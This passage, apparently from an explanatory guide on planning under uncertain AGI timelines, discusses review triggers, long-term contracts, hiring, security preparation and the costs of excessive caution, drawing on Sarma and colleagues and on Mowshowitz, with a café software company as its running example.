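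Finally, the company should decide in advance when it will reconsider its plan. It might choose 1 March 2027, or the day any model passes 95% of the company's ordering tests for less than $3 an order. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers. Their examples for policymakers include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also warn against tying a trigger to an automatic response, because people often disagree at the time about what a new ability means. The company's trigger should therefore only start a review.

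### Commitments that last for years

AGI forecasts are more useful for decisions that commit a company for longer. In the lognormal example, AGI has about a 3% chance of arriving in the three months after December 2026, so a team can ignore it when planning its next release. It has about a 61% chance of arriving within five years, which is too high to ignore in a five-year contract.

A customer that agrees to pay a fixed price until 2031 could end up paying far too much if AI makes the service much cheaper in 2029. A supplier that promises to use a particular model for five years takes a similar risk. Both sides can protect themselves without agreeing on a date for AGI, for example by reviewing the price every year or allowing either side to cancel after two years.

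Hiring decisions can have even longer-lasting effects. A company that stops training junior staff because it expects AGI in 2027 may be short of experienced people in 2032 if it is wrong. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to keep supporting research, infrastructure and training regardless of the forecasts, because talent takes years to develop and stopping and starting is costly. The same reasoning applies less strongly to companies, since they can hire people trained elsewhere.

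For security and safety, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. They judge that being unprepared for such a model would do far more harm than preparing too early. A company's defences also have to keep up with what attackers can do, whether or not its own product uses the latest models. The café software company should therefore restrict its agent's access to customers' bank accounts from the start, even without evidence that someone could exploit that access.

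Taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and that nobody can count the innovations that excessive caution prevents. They give priority to measures that are useful in every scenario, and want planners to say explicitly which measures make sense only if AGI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. For example, private tests and flexible contracts are useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047, while moving the whole staff onto a product that needs AGI makes sense only if the early forecasts are right.

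Mowshowitz applies a similar standard to plans for superintelligence. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 with no fallback. Few plans can fully avoid both problems. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, so they advise starting immediately with those that planners can carry out quickly.
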